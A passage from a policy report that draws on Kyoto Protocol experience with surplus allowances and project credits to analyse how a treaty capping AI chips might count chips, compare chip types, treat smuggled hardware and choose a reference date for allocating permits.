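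Prices stayed well below even the lower forecast. The 2009 average of about $13 is equivalent to $47 a tonne of carbon, and in 2012 a tonne of carbon cost less than €2. The forecast was right that Russia, the largest holder, would sell very little, but wrong about the price because the other sellers still had far more than buyers wanted. Russia accounted for only 100 million of the 1.8 billion AAUs that governments had hoped to sell, so the others planned to offer about seven times the remaining demand. A cartel would have had to include Ukraine and most of eastern Europe, where several governments needed cash during a recession.

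### Turning spare allowances into project credits

The Protocol also allowed countries with targets to sell credits from individual projects, through a mechanism called Joint Implementation. A company might, for example, repair leaking gas pipes in Ukraine and earn a credit, called an Emission Reduction Unit, for each tonne of emissions avoided. A buyer in another country could use the credit to cover a tonne of its own emissions. The host country had to cancel one AAU for each credit it issued.

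Cancelling an AAU for each project credit issued was meant to protect the climate against false credits. If a country with no spare allowances issues a credit for a cut that never happened, it is left one AAU short and has to make the cut somewhere else. But if a country with a surplus issues the same credit, it cancels an AAU it didn't need, in effect turning a spare allowance into a project credit. The buyer then emits an extra tonne, and nobody makes a cut to offset it.

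The conversion was profitable because companies in the EU's emissions trading system, which caps emissions from power stations and factories, could use project credits but not AAUs. When Emission Reduction Units began trading on an exchange in November 2010, the first sale was at €12.20, while AAUs were selling for €5 to €7.

By March 2015 countries had issued almost 872 million of these credits, nearly five times the number of AAUs traded in 2008 and 2009. For *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, a Stockholm Environment Institute study, Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) drew a random sample of 60 registered projects that reflected the mix of countries, project types and sizes. They assessed whether each project was "additional", meaning that it would not have gone ahead without the income from credits. To do this, they compared the date work began with the date the owners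 applied for credits, and examined whether the project would have paid for itself and whether similar projects were already common.

The claim to be additional was not plausible for 43% of the projects, which tended to be large and accounted for 73% of the credits in the sample. Another 12% of the credits were questionable, and the remaining 15% came from projects with a plausible claim. About 95% of all credits came from countries with a significant surplus. Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that the mechanism may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes, which matches the 872 million credits multiplied by 73% and by 95%. European companies used more than 560 million of the credits, which may have weakened the EU's cap by about 400 million tonnes.

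The largest group of credits, 26% of the total, came from 78 Ukrainian projects to stop old heaps of coal waste from catching fire, mostly by extracting the remaining coal. Ukraine registered almost all of them in 2012, at least four years after the work had begun. Their combined figures implied that they had extracted about 30% of all the coal produced in Ukraine. Similarly, most Russian projects to use gas that oil companies would otherwise have burned at the well had started six to nine years before an auditor reviewed them.

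Kollmuss and colleagues describe their ratings as subjective because they had to rely on public documents of uneven quality. The dates are harder to dispute, and a project's owner can hardly have depended on credits if they applied years after finishing it, unless they had expected the income from the start.

The approval process did little to stop such projects. About 97% of the credits went through a procedure that let the host country approve projects without international review. Project owners chose and paid their auditors, who faced no penalty for careless work under that procedure. In Russia and Ukraine, more than 80% of the credits raised significant concerns about quality. In Germany, which had no comparable surplus to draw on, 97% of the credits were of high quality.

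Spare allowances did not lead to bad credits everywhere. Poland also had a large surplus, yet 70% of its credits rated highly. The type of project probably made a difference. Of the six largest types, only the removal of nitrous oxide at nitric acid plants had high quality overall, and most of those plants were in the EU. The removal equipment earns a plant nothing apart from the credits, and ambitious European standards limited the number of credits many of these plants could claim. A system of chip permits with a side market in credits would be open to the same conversion if holders could back the credits with permits they did not need.

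### The Doha rules, step by step

Under the original rules, a country could carry over Joint Implementation credits equal to at most 2.5% of its assigned amount, and credits from projects in developing countries up to another 2.5%. Negotiators set no limit on carrying over AAUs, so the surplus from 2008–2012 could undermine the targets for 2013–2020.

den Elzen, Roelfsema and Slingerland (2009), in *Too hot to handle?*, estimated the damage for the Dutch government's environmental research agency. They started from the most ambitious targets that industrialised countries had offered for 2020 and varied what happened to the old surplus from the Kyoto period and to any new surplus that the 2020 targets would create.

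| Treatment of the surplus | Emissions of industrialised countries in 2020, compared with 1990 | Price per tonne of carbon dioxide | Net revenue of Russia and Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers may trade old and new surplus freely | −13% | $5 | $11 billion |
| Sellers may trade only the new surplus | −19% | $15 | $19 billion |
| Nobody may use either | −21% | $24 | $12 billion |

Free trade in the old surplus would have removed nearly a third of the promised cut. Russia and Ukraine earned most in the model when the old surplus stayed off the market. But a country that sells by itself cannot count on the others to withhold theirs, and a government may also want to keep its old allowances as insurance against fast growth at home.

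When governments met in Doha in 2012 to agree on the second period, Russia, Ukraine and Poland insisted on keeping their surpluses. The EU had no common position because Poland would not give up its own. Governments reached a compromise on the last day, and Carbon Market Watch described the terms soon afterwards.

A country that accepted a target for 2013–2020 could carry over its unused allowances (AAUs) into a reserve and draw on them if its emissions exceeded the new target. A country without a target, such as Russia, could not. Carry-over thus became a safety margin for growth, which is how some negotiators had originally defended the surplus.

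The next rule let a country buy AAUs from other countries' reserves only up to 2% of its own assigned amount for 2008–2012. In the earlier example, the country that held 460 million units and was short by 40 million could have bought only 9.2 million. For the fifteen EU members, which had a joint total of 19.6 billion, the limit was about 390 million. The limit hardly mattered, because the EU, Japan, Australia, Norway, Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Monaco declared that they would not buy any old surplus.

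A further clause dealt with new hot air, and it is the most important part of the agreement for choosing a baseline. Under this clause, a country loses any part of its new assigned amount that exceeds its average yearly emissions in 2008–2010 multiplied by the eight years of the new period. If the country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and now emits 65 million accepted a target of 80% of its 1990 level, its assigned amount would be 100 million × 80% × 8, or 640 million units. Eight years at its recent level come to 520 million, so it would lose 120 million units before the period began.

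Targets still referred to 1990, but the clause in effect replaced that baseline with average emissions in 2008–2010 for any country whose target was looser than its recent emissions. This removed the windfall without reopening the choice of base year, and because the clause used past emissions, nobody had to agree on a forecast.

Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan threatened to leave the second period, mainly because of this clause. Ukraine had emitted about 920 million tonnes in 1990, but only 430 million in 2008 and 370 million in 2009. If its industry had recovered, Ukraine would have had to draw on its reserve or buy allowances. It could also fairly complain that the three-year average included the worst year of a global recession. A baseline based on recent emissions prevents a surplus by removing the room for recovery that the transition economies had wanted at Kyoto.

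### The 14.1 billion allowances left over

The Doha agreement restricted the old AAUs without cancelling them. Carbon Market Watch's *Empty targets?* (2019) uses registry data to count 57.6 billion AAUs issued for 2008–2012. Countries had used 42.7 billion of these and still held 14.1 billion. The remaining 0.8 billion is close to the number that host countries turned into Joint Implementation credits. Russia held 5.1 billion and Ukraine 4.0 billion. Most other countries held far less, such as Romania with 0.5 billion. The 14.1 billion still held is higher than the estimate of 11 billion for hot air because some countries beat their targets for other reasons or covered part of their emissions with project credits instead of AAUs.

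In late 2019 the limits in the Doha agreement had still not taken effect, because too few countries had ratified it. The agreement entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it was supposed to govern. Australia had signalled that it would count its Kyoto surplus towards its target under the Paris Agreement, but its government dropped that plan in December 2020. In 2021 governments meeting in Glasgow agreed that trading under the Paris Agreement would admit only emission cuts made from 2021 onwards, apart from some older credits from projects in developing countries. AAUs from 2008–2012 therefore no longer have a practical use, though governments never made a general decision to cancel them.

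### Compliance without hot air

Every country that had a target and stayed in the Protocol complied with it. Shishlov and colleagues count 36 countries that took part fully. Only nine of them emitted more than their limits: Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. Their combined excess equaled about 1% of the yearly emissions that the Protocol capped, and they covered it by buying allowances and credits.

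The 36 countries beat their combined target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year. Hot air made up 2.2 billion of that, so they would still have met the target without it. Shishlov and colleagues tested other explanations in the same way. The rules for counting the carbon that forests and soils absorb contributed 0.4 billion tonnes a year, and the absence of the United States and Canada contributed a net 1 billion. Removing any one of these factors would not have made the countries miss the target, even without counting the 0.3 billion tonnes a year of credits from projects in developing countries.

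Hot air and the forest rules together add up to 2.6 billion tonnes a year. With neither, the group would have missed its target by about 0.2 billion tonnes a year before using any credits from developing countries. If the United States and Canada had also taken part, the shortfall would have been about 1.2 billion tonnes a year.

These sums assume that emissions would have been the same under a tighter limit, but with fewer spare allowances the price would have been higher and some countries would have cut more at home. The sums also count all of western Europe's reductions as earned, though only some were. Eichhammer and colleagues estimated that reunification had lowered German emissions by about 113 million tonnes a year by 2000. If that effect lasted until 2008–2012, it accounts for more than half of the 0.2 billion tonnes by which the group would have beaten its target without hot air.

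## Deciding what a compute census should count

Kyoto's negotiators argued about the base year, but they could take for granted that a tonne of carbon dioxide belonged to the country where the fuel was burned. Statisticians multiply the amount of fuel a country burns in a year by the fuel's carbon content, and governments already keep fuel records for tax purposes. The result is a flow, measured in tonnes per year. It can be wrong, as the range of estimates for Soviet emissions in 1990 showed, but nobody could change Ukraine's 1990 total by moving something across a border in 1991.

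AI chips are a stock, and a company can send servers abroad the week before a count, keep them in a warehouse, rent them to a foreign customer or scrap them a month after it. Whoever runs a compute census therefore has to decide what counts as holding a chip, and the choice of definition shifts permits from one holder to another.

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit group, published a draft treaty with detailed rules for declaring chips, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI designed its register to monitor how chips are used, so holders would want to declare few chips if each one brought an inspector. Using a register to share out permits would reverse that incentive. If holders received a permit for every chip they declared, they would want to declare many, including chips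 that are broken or belong to someone else.

### Owner, user or host country

Suppose an American cloud company owns 20,000 H100-equivalents in a data centre in a Gulf state and rents them all to a Japanese AI developer. Another 60,000 in the United States, 10,000 in the Gulf state and 10,000 in Japan are owned and used locally. A treaty caps the total at the existing 100,000 and gives each state permits for the chips the census credits to it.

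| Chips credited to | United States | Gulf state | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's country | 80,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Host country | 60,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| User's country | 60,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |

At the earlier invented price of 3,000 dollars a year per permit, permits for the disputed 20,000 chips would be worth 60 million dollars a year. If each of the three governments used the definition that suited it, those chips would be counted three times and the census total would be 140,000. A cap set at that figure would allow 40,000 more chips than actually exist.

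Each rule also causes trouble later. If the permits go to the Gulf state, it can charge the American company to run the company's own machines. If they go to Japan and the lease ends after two years, the company will own chips that it cannot run without buying permits from its former customer. Crediting the owner avoids both problems, but the company could easily move the credit to another country by selling the chips to a subsidiary there, even if the chips stayed where they were.

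Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who holds the world's AI chips, credits rented chips to the cloud company. Allocating permits this way would have given few to OpenAI and Anthropic, which rented most of their computing power in early 2026, and many to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Even ownership can be unclear, because some data centres belong jointly to a technology company and outside investors. The South Korean government procured 6,120 Nvidia B200 chips that a private firm, NHN Cloud, operates, according to State of AI's *Compute Index*. Crediting these chips to the government or to NHN Cloud gives the same national total, but the choice matters a great deal if permits go to firms.

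Crediting compute to its user would require records that outsiders rarely see. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* reports limited visibility into which hardware developers used to train which models. A user rule would also be politically awkward, because it would give China permits for rented foreign chips that American rules may forbid its companies to buy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding the foreign cloud capacity they rent, which a user rule would add. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a separate count, based on customs records that trace where chips ended up, which gives China about 10% of the computing power added since 2022. The two counts differ in scope as well as in the rule, so the gap between them does not show the effect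 of the rule alone.

MIRI's draft makes each government register the chips within its jurisdiction, while private owners keep their title. This is the sensible choice for finding chips, since an inspector has to go to a particular building, but a chip's location needn't decide who gets the permits. A register could list the host, owner and main user of every cluster, and the treaty could then credit the permits to only one of them.

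### Ordered, delivered, installed or running

The *Compute Index* lists 5,080 chips that the firm Datasection is installing in Japan, and 10,000 for Sydney and 4,696 for Bangkok that it has announced. These entries would add nothing to Datasection's total if a census counted only running chips, at most 5,080 if it counted chips on site, and 19,776 if it accepted announcements. Accepting orders or announcements favours companies that can sign large contracts, which they can cancel after the census. Counting only running chips favours companies that already have electricity over those whose servers are waiting for a grid connection.

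Counting chips on delivery seems a reasonable compromise if the census specifies which delivery, since a chip goes through several. Epoch AI mostly counts chips when the vendor records the revenue, which happens on delivery to its immediate customer, who may be a server assembler. Weeks or months can then pass before the chips are running in a data centre. Epoch AI also leaves out unsold stock held by Nvidia and other vendors. Including that stock in the census would give permits to the manufacturers.

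The lag matters because the stock grows so fast. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at the same rate, a count that runs three months behind deliveries would be about a fifth too low, and most of the missing chips would belong to whoever has been buying fastest. The census could instead count a chip once it has arrived at the site where it will operate and its serial number is on the register, which inspectors could check. Whether a chip is switched on is a poor test, since an owner could switch everything on for the day of the count.

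### Turning different chips into one number

A census that counted chips would treat 1,000 of Google's TPUv7s and 1,000 of Nvidia's older A100s as equal holdings. Measured by operations per second, the TPUv7s are equivalent to about 2,300 H100s and the A100s to about 315. If each permit also covered one chip, the owner of the A100s could replace them with TPUv7s and have about seven times the computing power without acquiring another permit. Counting chips would therefore favour holders of old or weak chips, and a cap based on that count would loosen with each new generation.

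Several definitions of the H100-equivalent are in use. MIRI's draft sets it at 990 trillion floating-point operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the format in which each number takes up 16 binary digits. The draft also gives a measure that adjusts for the format:

total processing performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication and one addition, hence the 2. For an H100 the result is 2 × 495 × 16, or 15,840.

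Epoch AI instead compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same method. An H100 runs about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but not every chip does. A chip that matched the H100 at 16 bits but ran no faster at 8 would count as one H100-equivalent under MIRI's 16-bit figure and about half of one under Epoch AI's method.

Operations per second also leave out memory. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American export controls, so it has only about 15% of the H100's rated speed at 8 bits, but its memory is slightly faster. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or nearly 1.5 million chips, before the US restricted them in 2025. Measured by operations per second, they equal about 220,000 H100s. But memory is often the bottleneck for inference, which means running a finished model, and an H20 can then do far more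 than 15% of the work of an H100.

Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposes an index for inference that also counts memory and communication between chips. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that, by this index, capacity for "agentic" inference, in which models carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit operations. If both figures describe the whole stock and nobody scrapped any chips, those already in place a year earlier make up 38% of the total by 8-bit operations but only 22% by the inference index, so the index gives recent buyers a larger share.

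Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, accept that memory and the links between chips affect what a cluster can do, but they prefer operations per second for triggering a pause in AI training because the measure is clear and consistent. The same reasoning applies to a census. Inspectors can look up a chip's rated speed, whereas governments would fight over how to weight speed, memory and links in an index, each wanting weights that favoured its own chips. Counting by rated speed would still be somewhat unfair. Epoch AI warns that the rated speed of Huawei's chips may not reflect real performance, so China could receive more permits than the chips' real performance justifies.

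A census could also measure how much chips are used over a period. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published by the AI Futures Project, suggest weighting the hours each type of chip ran by its quality, then adding them up in a common unit such as H100-equivalents. With the weights above, 10,000 hours on A100s become 3,150 H100-hours. The census would then measure computing as a yearly flow, like emissions, and a chip's location on any one day would matter less. But computing has no counterpart to fuel records that an outsider could trust. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) reports that someone who controls the host computer can reset or forge a chip's usage counters.

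### Old chips and consumer chips

A university with 1,000 A100s near the end of their lives would receive 315 permits. A year later it may have scrapped every chip and still hold the permits. The treaty could weight each chip by the years it has left. If chips last five years and the university's are four years old, it would get a fifth as many permits, or 63. That would remove most of the windfall, but would shift permits to whoever bought new chips most recently and penalise anyone who relies on second-hand hardware.

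Under MIRI's draft, broken and surplus chips count as working until officials certify their destruction. This makes sense for monitoring, because an owner could otherwise declare chips broken and secretly repair them. But if the same count determined how many permits owners received, they would earn money by keeping scrap. Ten thousand broken A100s would bring in 3,150 permits, worth over 9 million dollars a year at the invented price.

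Gaming cards and other consumer chips can also run AI models, and the draft acknowledges that there is no clear boundary between AI chips and other chips. It therefore sets a threshold by quantity, requiring governments to register any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents if the chips are in one place, share a fast network or work on the same tasks. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed the threshold.

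A census that used this threshold to award permits would be unfair to owners of scattered chips. A company with 15 H100-equivalents in each of ten unconnected offices would receive no permits, while a rival with 150 in one room would receive 150. The draft forbids owners to split up clusters to escape registration, but a permit census would also have to deal with owners who pool small holdings just before the count. Alternatively, the census could estimate the number of scattered chips from sales records and credit them to the state as a whole.

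### How inspectors would find the chips

MIRI's draft treaty gives governments 120 days to submit a register with the location, type and quantity of the chips in each cluster, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. They must update it at least every 90 days. They must also announce any planned transfer 14 days ahead, and the treaty's technical body has to approve it. These transfer rules would help a permit census too, because they make it harder to show the same chips to inspectors in two countries.

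The draft's timetable suggests that the 120-day register would be incomplete. Authorities would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but would need up to two years for the rest. MIRI expects most chips to be found early, because a few large sites hold the great majority. An early census might therefore get the world total nearly right but undercount the chips held in small clusters, leaving their owners with too low a baseline.

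Large sites are hard to hide because they use so much power. An H100 uses 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw 7 megawatts, and cooling and other equipment can roughly double that. Satellites can detect the substations and the waste heat. MIRI suggests also sending inspectors to aluminium smelters, which use comparable amounts of power, to check that nobody has converted them into data centers. Finding smaller clusters would take sales records from chip designers and server makers, interviews with technicians, and whistleblowers. MIRI is unsure how well the search would work at around 1,000 chips and expects it to become quite difficult below 100.

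Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry that tracks each chip from the factory, with checks on buyers. For chips already sold, somebody would have to work out where they went, and trade statistics are a poor guide. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) finds that domestic production and reported imports account for only half of the chips the United States consumes, probably because many arrive inside finished products. For China, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on verified AI computing systems as a lower bound because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque.

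Even careful counts can contain large mistakes. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its category for other owners. The correction removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of its estimated world total. In a permit census, a mistake of that size would have been worth $3 billion a year at the invented price.

### Chips held in breach of export controls

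The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have met some of the demand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the quantity smuggled in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press reports, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents leaving legitimate supply chains by the end of 2025, and adjusts that total for doubtful allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each one sells.

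| Estimate of chips smuggled into China | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security, 2024 only | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk analyst, through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diverted chips, through 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from dealers' sales, through 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
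| Epoch AI, combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ChinaTalk estimate and Epoch AI's dealer method both draw on the Center for a New American Security's estimate. Much of the range comes from a guess about how much smuggling investigators uncover. If they uncover 80%, each chip they find implies 1.25 smuggled chips in total, and if they uncover 10%, it implies ten. Epoch AI allows for any rate between those two, with a median of 25%.

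Customs data offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips, but chip trade statistics are too weak to rely on it heavily.

The combined range spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, about as much as all the computing power China is thought to have acquired legally or made itself. At the median, smuggled chips are roughly 3% of the world's stock, but leaving them out would cut China's count by a third. At the top of the range, leaving them out would cut China's count by more than half.

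China could object that the breach concerns American law, since selling these chips is legal inside China. American policy may also be changing. In January 2026 the US began to consider licences for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, which could permit up to a million chips, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Smuggled and licensed chips in the same rack in Shanghai might then be identical except for their paperwork. MIRI's draft, which depends on finding every cluster, makes no exception for clusters of smuggled chips.

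Giving permits for smuggled chips would reward evasion. At the invented price, 660,000 permits would be worth about 2 billion dollars a year, and under a fixed cap they would reduce everyone else's share. A Chinese company that had obeyed the rules and gone without the chips would receive nothing.

Leaving smuggled chips out of the census discourages owners from declaring them. A company that declared 10,000 of them would have to buy permits for 30 million dollars a year or switch the chips off. If it kept quiet, it would pay only if inspectors caught it. If the chance of being caught were 25% a year, the penalty would have to exceed 120 million dollars to make declaring cheaper. Undeclared chips would also run outside the cap, so a treaty that excluded smuggled chips could end up with more computing power in use than one that counted them.

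A permit that expires with the chip would reduce the conflict. The company could declare its 10,000 chips and run them until they wore out, but it would need to buy permits for their replacements. If the chips had three years left, the concession would be worth 90 million dollars in total instead of 30 million a year for as long as the cap lasted. This would still reward the smuggling, but it would also give the company a reason to declare the chips.

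## Choosing the reference date

Kyoto's exceptions to its 1990 base year show that changing the date alone can weaken a cap. A 1996 decision under the climate convention let Bulgaria and Poland use 1988, Romania 1989, and Hungary its average for 1985 to 1987. The treaty gave each of the four a cut of 6% or 8%, but because their emissions were higher in those earlier years than in 1990, Eastern Europe's average target became the 3.3% rise against 1990 already described. The exceptions also shrank the combined cut of all industrialised countries from about 5% to 4.7%.

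Victor and colleagues blame these earlier base years for most of the surplus they expected in Eastern Europe, but that is true in only some of their scenarios. The earlier base years added allowances for about 146 million tonnes of carbon over the five years. In the two scenarios where the world economy grew fast on fossil fuels, the region's surplus was only 60 and 47 million tonnes, so with a 1990 base year it would have run short. In the middle scenario, the surplus was 345 million tonnes, and the extra allowances made up 42% of it.

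These countries gained because the base year came before their emissions fell. The world's stock of AI chips has only grown so far, so an early reference date would instead favour holders whose stocks have grown more slowly than other holders' stocks.

### Three holders and four possible dates

The following example is hypothetical. A started early and grows steadily, B started late and buys fast, and export controls keep C's purchases small. At the end of each year they hold these stocks, in thousands of H100-equivalents:

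| Holder | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,200 |
| B | 200 | 800 | 3,000 |
| C | 300 | 400 | 600 |
| Total | 1,500 | 2,700 | 5,800 |

At the end of year 3, a treaty freezes the total at 5.8 million chips and divides permits in proportion to holdings at a reference date. Suppose the negotiators pick year 1 because their talks began then, which was one reason Kyoto used 1990. A held two thirds of the chips in year 1, so it receives 3.867 million permits and has 1.667 million to spare. C receives 1.16 million and has 560,000 to spare. B receives 773,000 permits for its 3 million chips, so it has to buy 2.227 million more or switch chips off.

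B's shortage equals the other two holders' spare permits, because the treaty issues exactly one permit per existing H100-equivalent. At $5,000 for a year's permit (invented, like the $3,000 used earlier), B pays $11.1 billion a year, of which A receives $8.3 billion and C $2.8 billion. A later date makes these payments smaller:

| Reference date | Permits for A | Permits for B | Permits for C | A gains | B pays | C gains |
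|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 3,867 | 773 | 1,160 | $8.3 bn | $11.1 bn | $2.8 bn |
| Year 2 | 3,222 | 1,719 | 859 | $5.1 bn | $6.4 bn | $1.3 bn |
| Three-year average | 2,726 | 2,320 | 754 | $2.6 bn | $3.4 bn | $0.8 bn |
| Year 3 | 2,200 | 3,000 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Permits in thousands.*

One formula covers every row with a single date:

permits ÷ current chips = growth of the total since the reference date ÷ the holder's own growth

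From year 1 to year 3, the total grew 3.87-fold. A grew 2.2-fold and gets 1.76 permits per chip. B grew 15-fold and gets about a quarter of a permit per chip. C only doubled, so it gets the most permits per chip, 1.93. C gains from an early date because the controls slowed its growth afterwards.

The spare permits of A and C are a windfall, but they are not hot air as this report uses the term, because nobody's holdings fell. A could also keep its spare permits instead of selling them. If its holdings kept growing at their latest rate of 47% a year, A would need all of its permits within 18 months, and B would have to give up one chip for each chip A added.

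With holdings growing this fast, the three-year average works like an earlier date rather than a compromise between the dates. The average total is 3.33 million. If growth was steady, the three holders reached that level about three months after the year-2 count, so averaging moves the date back by about nine months. An average makes more sense for a quantity that goes up and down, as emissions did in the recession of 2008–2009.

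A treaty that used an average would also have to specify how to calculate it. The average in the table adds up each holder's chips over the three years, so year 3, which had the most chips, gets 58% of the weight. Averaging each holder's percentage share instead would weight the years equally. B would then receive 1,831 thousand permits rather than 2,320 thousand and pay $2.4 billion more a year.

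### Limiting each holder to its own past level

Kyoto's total was the sum of the countries' separate limits, not a current world total shared out among them. If the chip treaty copied this method with year 1 as its reference date and a target of 100%, A would receive 1 million permits, B 200,000 and C 300,000.

That makes 1.5 million permits for 5.8 million chips. No holder would have spare permits, because each owns more chips than it did in year 1. But together they would have to switch off 74% of their computing power.

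The cut would be deeper with real chips. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) estimates that the stock researchers could track grew from roughly 2.5 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2024 to 21.3 million at the end of 2025. A treaty that capped every owner at its early 2024 level would have left about 12% of the end-2025 computing power running.

The windfalls in the table thus arise because the shares are based on year 1 and the total on year 3. A Kyoto-style target of 387% of year-1 holdings would produce the same result as the table's first row. If a single count sets both the shares and the total, every holder starts with exactly the permits it needs.

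### When holdings fall after the date

Hot air would appear only if holdings fell after the count, as in the earlier example of the company that lost a third of its chips. Suppose the treaty uses year 3 and B receives 3 million permits. If B then shrinks to 1.5 million chips, it has 1.5 million spare permits, worth $7.5 billion a year at the same price. Neither averaging nor a later starting date for the talks would have prevented this, because B's holdings were normal on the day of the count.

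Bankruptcy could shrink B, but its chips would probably survive. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that a data centre can serve as collateral for its owner's debts, so lenders could seize and sell the chips. If A bought them, A would also need B's permits. B's creditors would collect the value of the permits, but there would be no more spare permits than before.

The system as a whole gains spare permits only when chips leave the capped stock. A war could destroy some of the chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study of where companies build AI data centres, reports that the Iranian military has publicly threatened such sites in the Gulf, including OpenAI's Stargate data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Owners could also ship chips to a country outside the treaty and sell the permits. Those chips would keep running, and the permits' buyers could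 add more.

An investment slump would take longer to free permits, because a fast-growing stock consists mostly of new chips. Suppose a holder's purchases have grown 2.5-fold a year and each chip lasts five years. About 61% of its computing power is then less than a year old, and under 2% is in its last year of use. If the holder stops buying altogether, its stock shrinks as follows:

| Years after the last purchase | Stock lost if chips last five years | Stock lost if chips last three years |
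|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 2 | 5% | 36% |
| 3 | 15% | 100% |
| 4 | 39% | – |
| 5 | 100% | – |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that data centres replace their chips and servers every three to six years, so the true values probably fall between the columns or somewhat beyond the first. Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union took seven years to lose 34% of their carbon emissions. A chip holder that stopped buying could lose that share of its compute in two to four years, though its early losses would be deceptively small.

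Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether a slump is near. The Center for a New American Security's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) found that chip production had become the limit on expansion because demand was outrunning manufacturers' forecasts. Holders with unfilled orders are unlikely to shrink soon. But according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Companies that spend more than their operations bring in depend on lenders and investors, who can change their minds quickly.

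If the slump hit everyone, A and C would have spare permits too, and the price would fall towards zero, as the price of AAUs did by 2012. B's spare permits would then not be worth $7.5 billion. The windfall is large when one holder shrinks while the others still want to grow.

Current estimates of holdings could not show such a decline. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up sales without subtracting retired chips, on the reasonable ground that retirements hardly matter while the stock grows so fast. For example, Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, retired about half of its 17,000 older processors in 2023, but its fleet still grew to 53,000 that year. In a slump, the same method would keep counting chips that holders had scrapped.

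### How fast the stock grows

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running, depending on whether installation takes one quarter or two. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts global capacity at 17.1 million and its growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year.

The computing power added each quarter grew fastest in 2023, at a rate of roughly 6-fold a year. Epoch AI's Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the rate has since slowed to about 2.5-fold. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI cautions that the change is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. By contrast, Epoch AI reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled from the previous quarter to 2 million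 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. That is four fifths of the world stock that Cuofano gives for early 2024.

If the total stock also doubles every nine months, a reference date nine months before the freeze excludes half of the chips in existence at the freeze, and a date two years before excludes 84%. Kyoto's base year was already seven years old when delegates adopted it, but emissions change slowly enough that the delay mattered little outside the countries whose economies had collapsed. A chip treaty with a seven-year-old reference date would divide permits according to a tiny stock whose owners may since have left the business.

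Even a three-month difference in the reference date can matter. CoreWeave's data centres had 590 megawatts of electrical capacity at the end of September 2025 and 850 at the end of December, a rise of 44%. Over the same quarter, the world's stock of sold chips rose by 25%, from about 16 to 20 million H100-equivalents. If a treaty had capped the stock at its December level but allocated permits by September shares, CoreWeave would have received about 680,000 permits for about 780,000 running H100-equivalents. Buying the missing permits would have cost it about $500 million a year.

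### Which companies would gain from an earlier date

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five largest American owners of AI computing power, held 63% of the world's total in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Allocating permits for the 20 million H100-equivalents by the earlier shares would leave the five companies about 1.6 million permits short, and they would have to pay everyone else $8 billion a year to cover the gap.

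A split by company has to be reconstructed from estimates. Epoch AI estimated that by mid-2024 Nvidia had sold the equivalent of about 3 million H100s since the start of 2022, and that Google had the equivalent of about 650,000 more in its own TPUs. Epoch later estimated Microsoft's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue through 2024 at 21%, Meta's at 11%, Amazon's and Google's at 8% each, and Oracle's at roughly 5%. Multiplying these shares by Nvidia's 3 million gives the first column below.

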